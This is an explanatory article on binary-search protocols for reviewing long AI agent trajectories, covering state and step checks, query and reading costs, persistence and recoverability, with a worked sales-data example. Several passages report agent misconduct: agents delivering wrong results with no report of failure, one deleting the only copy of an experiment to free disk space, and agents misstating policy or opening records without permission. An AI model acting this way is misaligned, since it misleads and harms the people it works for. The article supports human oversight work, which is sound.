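# Binary-search protocols for human review of long trajectories

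## What is a binary-search review of a trajectory?

A binary-search review is a method for finding the step where a long piece of work went wrong. It suits any work that leaves a record, such as a mathematical derivation or the log of an AI agent (a language model that carries out a task by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next). The reviewer opens the record in the middle, rather than reading from the beginning, and judges whether the work is still sound at that point. If it is, the fault lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The reviewer then repeats the check on the half that contains the fault, and keeps halving until one step is left.

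*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed agent runs from programming, travel planning, web browsing and similar tasks, with an average of 156 recorded steps. In each run, human annotators marked the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired. The median distance from that error to the end of the run was 48 steps, and in 28.4% of the runs it was more than 100. A reviewer who reads backwards from the visible failure may therefore have to read many steps before reaching the error, and people who can judge specialised work have little time for this.

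### Trajectory, step, state and reviewer

A *trajectory* is the full record of the steps in a task and the states between them. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, write it as an alternating sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, ending in a final state. We number the steps from 1 to n and call the state after step t "state t", so state 0 is whatever the agent had before it did anything.

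A *step* is one action or inference that turns one state into the next. In a derivation, a step is one line inferred from earlier lines. For agents, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats a step as a thought, the action that follows it and the resulting observation from the environment.

The *state* is everything that later steps can depend on at a given point, including files, data, the plan and any claims the agent has already settled. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a test of long data analyses, includes scopes, definitions, assumptions and intermediate results in the state. If an agent decides at step 3 that an "active customer" is one who ordered in the last 90 days, that definition is part of every state from then on, even if no file contains it.

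Software that saves an agent's state has to draw this boundary. The training system in *SPROUT* (2026) saves the whole file system after each turn, along with the matching context (the text the model had in front of it). The checkpoints in *RippleCP* (2026) hold the workspace files, the transcript and the facts the agent has discovered, but not running processes, so anyone who inspected only the checkpoint would miss a fault inside a running process. Without saved states, someone has to rebuild them by rerunning the recorded commands. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried this on 94 runs of a coding agent and reproduced 70 exactly. The others printed values that changed between executions.

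The *reviewer* is the person who answers queries about the trajectory, or a substitute such as a test script or another language model.

### Three kinds of query

In a *state check*, the reviewer judges whether the state after step t is still sound, meaning it contains nothing wrong that later steps will rely on. In a *step check*, the reviewer judges whether one step is right, given the state before it. In a *half query*, the reviewer says which half of the remaining stretch contains the error.

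A step check and a state check can give different answers at the same point in a run. Suppose an agent doubles the figures in a column by mistake and, three steps later, adds them up correctly. The addition passes a step check because the agent did the sum properly with the numbers it had, but the total fails a state check. This is also why step checks don't suit binary search. A reviewer who finds step 8 correct learns nothing about steps 1 to 7, whereas one who finds state 8 sound knows that no damage from those steps remains in it.

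A half query cuts the stretch in two, but the reviewer has to look through both halves to answer it, so the first query requires looking through the entire trajectory. The name "binary search" can refer to a search by half queries or by state checks. In the 2025 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the reviewer is a language model. In one method, it goes through the log step by step and stops at the first mistake, which is a series of step checks. In the method they call binary search, the model receives the full log, says whether the mistake is in the upper or lower half, then receives that half and repeats. These are half queries, so the method's accuracy doesn't measure how well state checks would work.

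### A search through sixteen steps

In an invented example, a retailer asks an agent how much revenue each sales region brought in during 2025, with every order credited to the region where the customer now lives. The agent writes a plan (step 1), loads the order file (2), removes test orders (3), puts the dates into one format (4), keeps the orders from 2025 (5), drops the cancelled ones (6), converts all amounts to euros (7) and subtracts refunds (8). It then loads the customer table (9), standardizes the spelling of region names (10), joins the orders to the customers (11), sums revenue by region (12), calculates each region's share (13), compares the shares with 2024 (14), draws a chart (15) and writes a report (16).

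The report gives total revenue of €460,000, but the company's ledger has €400,000. No command failed and no error message appeared. A finance analyst, who trusts the original files and knows the ledger, has to find out what happened.

The analyst starts with state 8. It contains the plan, which matches the request, and a table of 8,000 orders. Each order number occurs once, every date falls in 2025, no amount is missing, and the amounts add up to €400,000. State 8 is good, so the search narrows to steps 9 to 16.

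State 12, halfway along that stretch, contains a small table with one row per region. The analyst adds up the rows and gets €460,000, so state 12 is bad and the error could have entered at any step from 9 to 12.

State 10 is good, but the analyst has to work out why the customer table has 2,300 rows for 2,000 customers. The extra rows are correct because 300 customers moved house, and each has one row for the old address and one for the new, with a column marking the current one. The region names are uniform and none is missing, and the order table has not changed since state 8.

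Only steps 11 and 12 remain, and state 11 separates them. It contains the joined table, which should have 8,000 rows, one per order, but has 9,200. Sorting the table by order number reveals that 1,200 orders appear twice, once under the customer's old address and once under the new one, so state 11 is bad.

States 10 and 11 are a *crossing*, a pair of neighbouring states of which the reviewer judges the earlier good and the later bad. The damage happened between them, so the analyst names step 11 after four answers, which is log₂ 16. The analyst then reads a step for the first time. Step 11 is a single line of code that joins the two tables on the customer number without first selecting the current addresses.

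Real agents make this sort of mistake, and they tend not to report it. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent had scored zero and found that 405 had delivered a normal-looking result with no report of failure. In one case, an agent that had to put two top-five rankings side by side merged them without a rule for pairing the entries and produced a tidy table of 25 rows. In a case from *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, duplicate account rows in an early table inflated a company's total spending in a later table from 25,000 to 35,000.

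Software can also run checks like the analyst's on row counts and missing values. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* describes a 2026 system whose monitor detected a faulty merge from a 260-fold increase in rows and a jump in empty values. pandas, a Python library for working with tables, can optionally check during a merge whether the keys are unique, which could have stopped the agent's step 11 with an error.

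### What the search takes for granted

The procedure assumes that the starting state is good. If someone had corrupted the order file before the agent opened it, every state would be bad, the analyst would answer "bad" four times, and the search would end at step 1, even though step 1 didn't cause the error.

Binary search also assumes that the end state is bad and that the reviewer knows this beforehand. If the report had been right and the ledger out of date, a careful analyst would have found states 8, 12, 14 and 15 all good and wrongly blamed step 16. A run can end badly without failing a test. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The run counted as solved, although that directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment. For a reviewer who cares about the experiment, the end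 of that run is bad, and the state check is whether the directory still exists.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to judge each state the search selects. The ledger made this easy for the analyst at states 8 and 12, but few tasks have one. At states 10 and 11, the analyst had to work out what the tables should contain.

Given these assumptions and correct answers, a crossing must exist, because a sequence that begins good and ends bad has to change somewhere. Concluding that the crossing marks the *first error*, the earliest wrong step in the trajectory, also requires *persistence*, meaning that once a state is bad, every later state is bad too. An agent that makes a mistake and then repairs it breaks persistence, and the search can miss the repaired mistake.

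### Why the location is worth finding

Rahman and colleagues describe a verdict on the whole run as a single bit. The retailer's analyst had that verdict from the start but could do very little with it. Once the analyst knows that the error is in step 11, they can fix it by adding one line that selects the current addresses.

The location also determines where to restart. The first ten of the agent's sixteen steps were sound, so a new run can begin from state 10 and keep their results. The run has to start before the cause of the failure, not just before its symptom. Shen and colleagues define a symptom as the place where a failure becomes visible, such as an error message or a failing test, and a cause as the earlier step that made it inevitable. In the retailer's case the symptom is the total in the report, and an agent that restarted from state 15 would write the report again from the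 same inflated figures. Restarting from a saved state can be quick. In *RippleCP*, restoring a coding agent's checkpoint took just under ten seconds on average.

Developers also use locations as training data. A process reward model scores the individual steps of a solution, and it is trained on examples of right and wrong steps. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses binary search to look for the first wrong step in mathematical solutions that end in a wrong answer. Language models take the place of the reviewer. They try to finish the solution from an intermediate point, and their success rate is used to judge that point. Under the labelling convention the paper describes, every step before the first wrong one counts as correct and every step after it as incorrect. One location is therefore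 enough to label a whole solution, though rather crudely. The retailer's step 12 would count as incorrect, even though the agent correctly summed the table it had.

### Where the idea comes from

Programmers have long searched a program's history this way. Git, which stores the saved versions of a project's source code, has a command for it called `git bisect`. The user names a broken version and an older one that worked. Git then retrieves a version from the middle of the range, and the user compiles it, tests it and types "good" or "bad". In the manual's example, 675 versions remain after the current one, and Git estimates roughly ten more steps. After one answer, 337 versions and roughly nine steps remain. A script can answer in the user's place.

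In Git, saved versions, or commits, correspond to states in a trajectory, and the difference between two neighbouring commits corresponds to a step. In *Fighting regressions with git bisect*, Couder (2009) explains that searching for the first bad commit is useful because a commit ideally contains only a small set of changes, and a fault is much easier to understand and fix when there is little to check. The same reason applies to an agent's run. His analysis of the algorithm assumes that there is one first bad commit and that all its descendants are bad (persistence). Some versions do not compile, so the user cannot judge them and can skip them. If the skipped versions are next to the first bad commit, Git can only print a list of candidates.

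*FReD* (Arya, Denniston and colleagues, 2012) applied the search to a single execution rather than to the history of a program's text. Its debugger is for crashes whose cause occurred long before the crash. The programmer writes a condition that held early in the run but no longer holds at the crash, for instance that a list has at most a million entries. FReD saves checkpoints and can replay the execution from any of them. It first finds two successive checkpoints between which the condition stops holding, then repeatedly halves the stretch between them until it reaches the responsible statement. For N executed statements, the method needs at most log₂ N evaluations of the condition by the paper's count, or about 46 for a full day at a billion statements per second.

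One of their test cases was a crash in the database program MySQL that occurred about once in a thousand client connections. FReD took just under seven minutes to trace it to an instruction that had overwritten a pointer. Arya and colleagues do not promise that FReD finds the earliest transition. A condition may turn bad, recover and turn bad again, and FReD returns one of the transitions to bad. They consider this enough because each is an occurrence of the bug.

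`git bisect` and FReD both search a timeline, while Ehud Shapiro's program debugging of the early 1980s searched a program's tree of procedure calls. With `git bisect` and FReD, a test or a logical condition can usually settle whether a state is good. An agent's state may include a half-finished plan or a definition that nobody wrote into a file, so a person often has to judge whether it is good.

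## How many queries does the search need, and what does each one cost?

The retailer's analyst found one faulty step among sixteen with four state checks. If every answer is correct, ten checks are enough for 1,024 steps and twenty for a million, and no other method using yes-or-no questions does better in the worst case. But reviewers spend most of their time reading, and binary search can cut the number of checks from hundreds to ten while doubling the amount the reviewer has to read.

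### The upper bound

The search needs only two markers, the latest state the reviewer has judged good (g) and the earliest state judged bad (b). *BISCEPTER* (2026), a tool for searching the version histories of large system software, tracks the same pair. At the start, g is 0 and b is n, because the reviewer knows that the starting state is good and the end state is bad, so the gap between the markers is n steps.

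In each round, the reviewer checks the state halfway between the markers, rounding down if the gap is odd. If that state is good, g moves up to it, and if it is bad, b moves down to it. Either way, the gap shrinks to half its size (rounded up, at worst). g still marks a good state and b still marks a bad one. This is the search's *invariant*, a statement that stays true through every round. When the gap reaches 1, g and b are neighbours, so they form a crossing, and the step between them turned a good state into a bad one.

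With persistence, that step is also the first error, because if any state before g were bad, g would be bad too.

For 1,024 steps, the gap goes from 1,024 to 512, 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, which takes ten checks. In general, k checks are enough for n steps whenever n is at most 2ᵏ, and the smallest such k is ⌈log₂ n⌉, the base-2 logarithm of n rounded up. A run of 156 steps, the average in *LongRCA Bench*, takes at most eight checks. Doubling the length of a trajectory adds only one check. In a search of the Linux kernel's history that Couder reproduces, Git estimates roughly 14 checks for 10,928 versions.

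When n is not a power of two, some errors take fewer checks than others. *Theoretical analysis of git bisect* (Courtiel, Dorbec and Lecoq, 2023) gives an example with five versions, the last of which has the bug. The search tests version 2 first. It needs three tests if the bug entered at version 3 or 4, and two if it entered anywhere else.

A reviewer can also stop before finding the exact step. *SearchAuditor* (2026) includes a benchmark of failed search-agent runs that gives each critical error step a tolerance span, so a near miss can still count as correct. Narrowing 1,024 steps to eight takes seven checks, instead of the ten needed to reach a single step, and the reviewer can then read those eight.

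### The lower bound

No series of fewer than ten yes-or-no questions is guaranteed to find the error among 1,024 steps. One answer can separate two possibilities, two answers can separate four, and k answers can separate at most 2ᵏ. Nine answers can therefore separate at most 512, so at least two of the 1,024 steps would produce the same nine answers, and the reviewer couldn't tell which of them contained the error. To identify one step out of n for certain, the reviewer needs 2ᵏ to be at least n, so the minimum number of questions is again ⌈log₂ n⌉.

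*Lower Bounds*, one of Jeff Erickson's algorithms lectures at the University of Illinois, presents this argument with a decision tree. Each branching point is a question, each branch is an answer, and each endpoint is a conclusion. A tree with n different conclusions needs at least n endpoints, so if every question has two answers, the tree must be at least ⌈log₂ n⌉ questions deep. Courtiel and colleagues use the same tree to prove the bound for version histories.

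The argument applies whatever the questions are about, so it covers state checks, step checks, half queries and unusual questions such as "Does the faulty step have an even number?" Choosing the questions at random doesn't help much. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) proves this for searches in which each comparison shows whether a hidden position is earlier than, later than or the same as a chosen one. For any fixed chance of success, the average number of comparisons must grow at least in proportion to log n.

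Queries with more than two possible answers can reduce the number of queries needed, but they may not reduce the reviewer's work. Suppose each query shows the reviewer three evenly spaced states and asks in which of the four stretches the trajectory went wrong. Five queries are then enough for 1,024 steps, because 4⁵ is 1,024, but the reviewer may have to judge fifteen states rather than the ten in a binary search. At the extreme, the single query "Which step is wrong?" leaves the whole search to the reviewer.

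### Why step checks lose the saving

A search can need far more questions than the lower bound of ⌈log₂ n⌉ if only some kinds of question are allowed. *Lower Bounds* gives the example of finding the largest of n numbers. If any yes-or-no question is allowed, such as whether the largest number is in an odd-numbered position, ⌈log₂ n⌉ questions are enough. If the only question allowed is which of two numbers is larger, the task takes n − 1 comparisons.

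Step checks have the same weakness. Suppose exactly one of n steps is faulty, and the reviewer can make only step checks. An adversary argument shows how many checks the reviewer may need. Erickson's *Adversary Arguments* (2009) introduces the technique with three-card monte, a street game in which a tourist bets on which of three face-down cards is the queen. The dealer has secretly removed the queen, so the tourist always picks a wrong card. The dealer then slips the queen under a card the tourist didn't pick and pretends it was there all along. Similarly, an adversary leaves the error's position open and gives whatever answers prolong the search, provided that some possible trajectory fits all of them. The reviewer can't distinguish the adversary from someone who fixed the position in advance, so any method that always works must also work against the adversary.

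Here the adversary answers "right" to every step check. After n − 2 checks, two steps remain unexamined, and either could be the faulty one. Checking one of them settles which it is. The worst case is therefore n − 1 step checks, or 1,023 for a trajectory of 1,024 steps. The order of the checks doesn't change this, because the adversary answers "right" whichever step is checked. If the error is equally likely to be anywhere, a reviewer who checks the steps in order needs about 512 checks on average.

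The difference comes from how many suspects each answer eliminates. `git bisect` scores each version by the minimum number of suspects that testing it would eliminate, then tests the version with the highest score. In a single line of n states, the middle one scores about n/2. A step check would score 1, because the answer "right" eliminates only that step.

State checks can lose their advantage too if the work doesn't form a single line. Courtiel and colleagues describe an "octopus", a history whose final version merges n − 1 versions developed independently. If a test finds one of those versions clean, the others are as suspect as before, so the worst case is again n − 1 tests. They prove that the worst case for any history with n suspects lies between ⌈log₂ n⌉ tests, as in a single line, and n − 1, as in an octopus. An agent that gives separate jobs to many helpers and merges their results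 at the end has a trajectory closer to an octopus than to a single line.

### What remains without persistence

Programmers usually call persistence "monotonicity". According to *Time Travel* (2025), which combines `git bisect` with a language model, this assumption "rarely holds" in practice, mainly because some tests pass and fail inconsistently. That is a problem of wrong answers, which has its own remedies. Persistence can also fail when every answer is correct. *Finding Regressions in Projects under Version Control Systems* (Bendík, Beneš and Černá, 2017) describes a bug that enters a program, disappears a few versions later because of an unrelated change, and then returns.

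The search still ends at a crossing in such cases, within ⌈log₂ n⌉ checks. The proof of the upper bound used persistence only in its last step, to show that the crossing was the first error. The invariant needs only a good left end, a bad right end and correct answers. Bendík and colleagues make the same point about `git bisect`, which finds adjacent good and bad versions even when persistence fails.

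This guarantee depends on knowing the states at both ends. *Adversary Arguments* considers a row of n hidden digits, each 0 or 1, and asks whether any 0 is immediately followed by a 1. If 0 stands for a good state and 1 for a bad one, that pattern is a crossing. When n is even, an adversary can force the searcher to look at every digit to find out whether the pattern occurs. If the searcher knew that the first digit was 0 and the last was 1, they would already know that it occurs, because the row must change from 0 to 1 somewhere.

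The crossing from good to bad that the search finds may not be the first error. Suppose that in a run of sixteen steps, step 3 damages a file, step 6 restores it, and step 11 damages it again for good. The reviewer finds the state good after step 8, bad after step 12, good after step 10 and bad after step 11, and so names step 11. That step did cause the final damage, but the reviewer never learns about step 3.

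When a later step can repair an error, no method based on state checks can guarantee finding the first error with only a few checks. Suppose an adversary answers "good" for every state the reviewer checks from 1 to n − 1, and the reviewer stops with some state j unchecked. If all the unchecked states are good, the first error is step n. But if state j is bad and the next step repairs the damage, the first error is step j. Both trajectories fit all the answers, so whichever step the reviewer names, the adversary can produce the other trajectory. The reviewer therefore has to check all n − 1 states. For 1,024 steps, a guarantee requires 1,023 checks, compared with the 10 that binary search needs when errors persist.

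A reviewer who instead wants the last crossing faces the same problem in reverse, with an adversary who answers "bad" every time. Bendík and colleagues looked for the last crossing because finding an earlier bug that someone has already fixed usually doesn't help repair the current version. They tested several searches on recorded test results from 84 open-source projects, with 1,069 failing versions to explain. Binary search never needed more than 16 queries, while working backwards one version at a time took up to 3,458. But binary search found the last crossing in only 29% of cases.

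They also tried a compromise, which they call multiplying search. It steps back from the end, doubling the gap each time (1, 3, 7, 15 places back and so on), until it reaches a good state. It then repeats the procedure between that good state and the last bad state it checked. This found the nearest crossing in 86% of cases and took between 1 and 101 queries. It can still miss a crossing if the good states just before it fall inside a gap.

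### Counting the reading

All these bounds treat every query as taking the same effort. If the reviewer can't judge a state without reading the steps that led to it, the effort of the search is instead measured by the number of steps they read.

A reviewer who reads in order and stops at the error reads (n + 1)/2 steps on average, if the error is equally likely to be at any step and the reviewer recognizes it on reaching it. Binary search requires more reading, because the reviewer reads the first n/2 steps to judge the middle state, then half of the remaining stretch, or n/4 steps, for the next check, then n/8, and so on. When n is a power of two, the total is n/2 + n/4 + … + 1 = n − 1 steps, about twice as many as reading in order.

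Some of this is rereading, because when the middle state is bad, the next state to check lies inside the stretch the reviewer has just read. A reviewer with a perfect memory could skip the repeats, but would still read about two-thirds of the trajectory on average. The reviewer always reads the first half. Half the time the error is there, and nothing new is left to read. Otherwise, the search continues in the unread half. If D(n) is the average number of steps read in a trajectory of n steps, then D(n) = n/2 + D(n/2)/2, which comes to about 2n/3. This is more than n/2 because the reviewer keeps reading past the error to reach the next state to check.

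Half queries require even more reading. The reviewer reads the whole remaining stretch in every round, so the total is n + n/2 + n/4 + … + 2 steps, or about 2n. The worst arrangement is a reviewer who remembers nothing between queries and reads from the beginning up to the state in question each time. Each query then requires reading n/2 steps on average, and the total is about (n/2) log₂ n.

| Method, for 1,024 steps | Queries | Steps read, with repeats |
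|---|---|---|
| Read in order, stop at the error | about 512 on average | about 512 on average |
| Halve, reading from the last good state to the middle | 10 | 1,023 |
| Halve, looking through the whole remaining stretch | 10 | 2,046 |
| Halve, rereading from the beginning each time | 10 | 5,120 on average |
| Halve, judging each state by itself | 10 | none, but 10 states to inspect |

Zhang and colleagues measured how many tokens (the word fragments that language models process) half queries use when a language model is the reviewer. On the failure logs of a hand-built team of agents, their binary search used 34,659 tokens. Giving the model the full log once and asking for the faulty step used 17,106. The binary search therefore used 2.03 times as many, very close to the 2n in the calculation. Going through the log step by step used 87,720 tokens, presumably because each query repeated earlier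 parts of the log, which a person who remembers them wouldn't need to reread.

Steps also differ in how long they take to read. Zhang and colleagues had three experts mark the decisive step in 184 failure logs, which took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log. Many of the logs were short, and those from the automatically generated teams had at most ten steps. The annotators spent that time working out what had happened. If an agent had searched the web, for example, they had to visit the same websites to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

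### When the history can stay unread

Using few queries saves effort only when the reviewer can judge a state without reading its history. If judging a state takes as long as reading 20 steps, ten checks take as long as reading 200 steps, compared with an average of about 512 steps when reading in order. The gap widens for longer trajectories, because doubling the length doubles the average number of steps read in order but adds only one check.

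Software testing often meets this condition. A programmer who uses `git bisect` can build and test a version without reading any of the changes that led to it. A test can still be slow. Courtiel and colleagues mention that a single query can take up to a full day in large projects such as the Linux kernel. At that rate, the 14 tests in Couder's example would take two weeks, and testing all 10,928 versions would take almost thirty years.

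Reaching a state can take longer than judging it. When FReD traced the MySQL crash, it evaluated the programmer's condition 93 times, which took 1.69 seconds in total out of a 406-second search. Restarting the program from saved checkpoints took another 24 seconds. Arya and colleagues note that a naive search might re-execute some statements in every round. To avoid this, FReD can save new checkpoints during the search, so that each round starts from a good state close to the one it examines.

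A program can sometimes replace the reviewer's judgement of an agent's run by testing whether the agent can still succeed from a given state. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning from the Irrecoverable* while training agents that use tools to solve mathematics, science and programming problems. They keep a failed trajectory up to its middle step and run several *continuations*, in which the agent tries to finish the task from there. If any continuation succeeds, the search moves to the later half, and otherwise to the earlier half. It ends at what they call the first irrecoverable step.

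For a trajectory of K steps, the number of states to test grows only with log K, but each test requires several continuations, each of which generates the rest of the run. With eight continuations per state, a search through 1,024 steps would generate about 41,000 new steps, assuming that each continuation is as long as the part it replaces. Liang and colleagues limit the computation by searching only one failed trajectory at a time. They also run more continuations from states where the model is unusually uncertain after a tool's reply, since they expect the critical error to be nearby. Nobody has to read the new steps, because the method only checks whether each final answer is correct.

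## When can an intermediate state be checked on its own?

A reviewer can rely on state checks without reading the history if the record of the state is complete, the reviewer has a standard to judge it by, judging it is much quicker than reading the history, and every state after a bad one is also bad. Many tasks meet only some of these conditions.

### The four conditions

A record is complete if it contains everything that later steps depend on. A reviewer can test this by comparing two runs that reach the same recorded state by different routes. If the runs then continue differently, and chance doesn't explain it, the record is missing something. Suppose an airline's agent may change a booking only after the customer has proved their identity. Proving it doesn't change the booking database, so a record of the database alone is incomplete. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and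 Thomas (2026) therefore divide an agent's environment into stored data and session state, which includes whether the customer has logged in.

The standard used to check an intermediate state has to fit the work done so far. The retailer's analyst could compare state 8 with the company's ledger because the agent had already dropped the cancelled orders and subtracted the refunds. The same comparison would have failed at state 5, even though the agent had made no mistake, because the cancelled orders were still in the table.

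The length of the run determines how quick a state check must be. In a run of 156 steps, binary search is faster than reading in order only if each check takes less time than reading about ten steps.

Whether badness persists depends on the task, and also on what exactly the reviewer asks about each state.

### Four kinds of work

**A proof with stated lemmas.** Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, reproduces a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing explained how one person could check another's program. Turing started with a sum of five four-digit numbers. A checker who sees only the numbers and the total has to check the whole addition at once, because each column carries into the next. If the person who did the sum also writes down the total of every column, the checker can verify each column separately. Turing wanted programmers to do the same by writing assertions about the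 states their program passes through. His example program computes factorials by repeated addition, and one of its assertions is that a certain memory location holds r!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to r.

Lemmas, the intermediate results of a mathematical proof, also record intermediate states. A lemma states everything that later steps may take from its proof, so the record is complete, and a false lemma remains a premise until someone withdraws it. Turing's checker has to confirm that every assertion follows from earlier ones, which is a step check. In a binary search, the reviewer has to decide whether a lemma is true without reading its proof. Judging an assertion on its own is easy in the factorial program, where the location should hold 24 when r is 4. In a research proof, a lemma may be as hard to judge as the theorem. A counterexample shows that a lemma is false, if the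 reviewer can find one, but a true lemma can have a faulty proof, and checking only whether the lemma is true misses that error.

In a code repository with tests, a computer can check an intermediate state by running the test suite. The files make up most of the state, although installed packages and running services may lie outside the repository. Damage also tends to persist. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites ChainSWE, a benchmark in which a coding agent fixes several bugs in one repository in turn. The success rate per bug was 58.9% when the earlier bugs had correct fixes, but 36.5% when the agent continued from its own earlier work.

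Intermediate states are hard to check on their own mostly because the work is unfinished. An agent that renames a function in forty files may leave the program unable to compile until it reaches the last one, so a test run partway through would fail even though the agent has made no mistake. Git's binary-search tool, git bisect, has the same problem with versions that can't be tested, and its manual suggests trying a nearby version instead. A reviewer of an agent's run can also check a nearby state, but this locates the error less exactly.

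In the benchmark from *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), an agent serves customers by changing records in a database. When the run ends, software compares the database with a gold state, the database that the correct actions would produce. The comparison takes no human effort. Damage also persists, because the environment has no operation that restores a previous state. But the gold state describes the end of the task, so even a faultless run won't match it halfway through. The database also omits much of what the agent said and read.

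**A research agent** is the hardest of the four cases, because the state that matters is what the agent believes. Some of its beliefs are in notes or a memory file, and others are only in its context. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, warns that a hedged finding can become an unhedged one when an agent condenses its notes. If the agent finds at step 40 that a drug may have helped in one small trial, then writes in its summary at step 60 that the drug works, a reviewer who sees only the summary can't tell what the agent dropped. The reviewer has to check the summary against the evidence, which can take as long as reading the steps.

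Bad beliefs don't always persist, since an agent may correct one by returning to the source. A belief can also become bad without any faulty step, for instance when a journal retracts a result that the agent stored an hour earlier.

### Asking about the past or about the present

At any point in a run, a reviewer can ask whether anything has gone wrong so far or whether the present state is sound. Which of the four conditions will cause problems depends on which question the reviewer asks.

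Once the answer to the question about the past is yes, it stays yes by definition, since anything that had gone wrong by step 8 had also gone wrong by step 20. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines requirements that behave this way. A *safety property* forbids some "bad thing", and any execution that violates it has an identifiable point after which no continuation can satisfy the property. For example, "the agent never emails customer data to outsiders" is a safety property because nothing the agent does after sending such an email can undo the violation.

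If the question at each checkpoint is whether an error has occurred so far, the search always ends at the first error, provided that the answers are correct. However, the reviewer can answer only by reading the history, so the search doesn't reduce the amount of reading.

A reviewer can quickly judge whether the current state is acceptable when the record and the standard are good. But the answer can change from no back to yes, as when an agent damages a file and later restores it. Checking only the current state also misses any forbidden act that left no trace in it. In the model that Cao and colleagues use, only write actions change the environment, so an agent can open a record it has no right to see, or tell a customer about a refund rule it invented, and leave the environment unchanged.

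The researchers measured how often a good final state hides a bad procedure on τ-bench, a widely used test in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers. The agents were GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. Depending on the model and the type of task, between 27% and 78% of the runs that τ-bench counted as successes had broken at least one requirement on how the agent should act or communicate. GPT-5 judged the runs, and the researchers checked all 131 such airline runs by hand and confirmed about 94% of its verdicts. In those airline runs, false statements about company policy or retrieved data, which inspecting the database could not have revealed, made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 55% of Mistral's and 65% of Kimi's. The count is a poor measure of harm because it treats a slight misstatement and an unauthorized refund alike.

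*Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a milder case. An airline agent got full marks for its final database, but after cancelling a reservation, it skipped the step of looking up the record to confirm the change. The cancellation had worked, so the missing check did not affect the database. If the cancellation had failed without an error, the agent would have assumed it had succeeded.

A developer can let reviewers answer questions about the past from the current state alone by adding a record of past events to that state. In program verification, this record is known as a history variable. For example, a mail server could keep a list of every address the agent has written to, in a place the agent can't edit. The reviewer at step 512 then reads the list instead of 512 steps. Because entries are never removed, an address on the list at one step will also be there at every later step. However,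 the developer has to decide in advance what to record.

### Correct or merely recoverable

A reviewer can also ask whether the goal is still reachable from the current state. In principle, the reviewer can answer this without knowing the history. Once the goal becomes unreachable, it stays unreachable, because if it could be reached from a later state, it could also have been reached from every earlier state by passing through that later one.

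Whether the agent can still reach the right answer is a much weaker standard than soundness. When the retailer's agent joined the two tables badly at step 11, state 11 was wrong, but the original files were intact and the agent could have redone the join. The same was true of every later state up to the end. A reviewer who asked whether the right figures were still obtainable would have answered "yes" each time and missed the error at step 11.

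*Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) tests whether a state that contains an error is recoverable, as part of a method for training a model with the help of a teacher model. The teacher starts from the state and tries several times to finish the task. It then undoes the error and tries the same number of times, with the same remaining budget of steps and tokens. If at least half of the attempts with the error succeed, the state counts as recoverable. If at most a quarter of them succeed but at least half of the attempts without the error do, it counts as "irreversible but avoidable". All other states count as ambiguous.

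A recoverable state in this sense has something wrong with it. Whether a state counts as recoverable also depends on who continues the work and how much budget is left. The agent that produced a state may be unable to recover from it even when a strong teacher can. A yes-or-no label also hides how success rates can rise and fall during a run.

### How often does a failed run put its goal out of reach?

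Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, checked at every point of several hundred failed runs whether the correct final database was still reachable. They used τ-bench because its verdict depends on the final database and because anyone can replay an agent's actions there without a language model. For each task, they created a target by making the correct changes to a fresh database. They then replayed each failed run up to every intermediate point, applied the correct changes that were still outstanding, and compared the result with the target. They define the decisive step as the one at which the target stops being reachable.

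Only 66 of 596 failed runs (11.1%) had a decisive step. All the runs came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It had a decisive step in 56 of its 154 failed airline runs, but in only 10 of its 442 failed retail runs.

They repeated the test with other agents and environments. In τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench, they used the benchmark's own database comparisons. In SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, they applied a reference repair after every cut and reran the tests.

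| Agent | Environment | Share with a decisive step | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | τ²-bench, telecom | 87.4% | 199 |
| GPT-4.1 | τ²-bench, retail | 63.3% | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | τ-bench, airline | 36.4% | 154 |
| CoderForge-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 7.6% | 198 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | τ-bench, retail | 2.3% | 442 |
| Mistral-24B | τ-bench, airline | 0% | 30 |

The share varies with the agent as well as the task, so none of these figures applies to agents in general. The models are also weak by late-2026 standards, and stronger ones may have a different mix of failures.

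The coding figure is the least reliable. When Naagarajan and Streif tested only whether the reference patch could still be applied to the agent's files, 52.4% of runs counted as unrecoverable instead of 7.6%. They also report locating a decisive step in 120 of the 198 coding runs, which is hard to reconcile with only about 15 runs (7.6%) being unrecoverable.

The method is also limited because it tries only one fixed repair, the standard solution. A "no" means that this solution no longer works from that point, although another might. For the same reason, the answer could change back to "yes". For example, an agent might change an address that the standard solution never touches, so that the solution can no longer reach the target, and then change it back.

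### Failures without a faulty step

Most of the failures in the τ-bench runs were *omissions*, in which the agent stops while the goal is still within reach. In one airline run, a larger Llama model looked up the customer's details, then transferred them to a human without making the change the task required. The run had four steps, no error message and a polite ending. The agent could still have made the change at the end, so no earlier action had put the goal out of reach.

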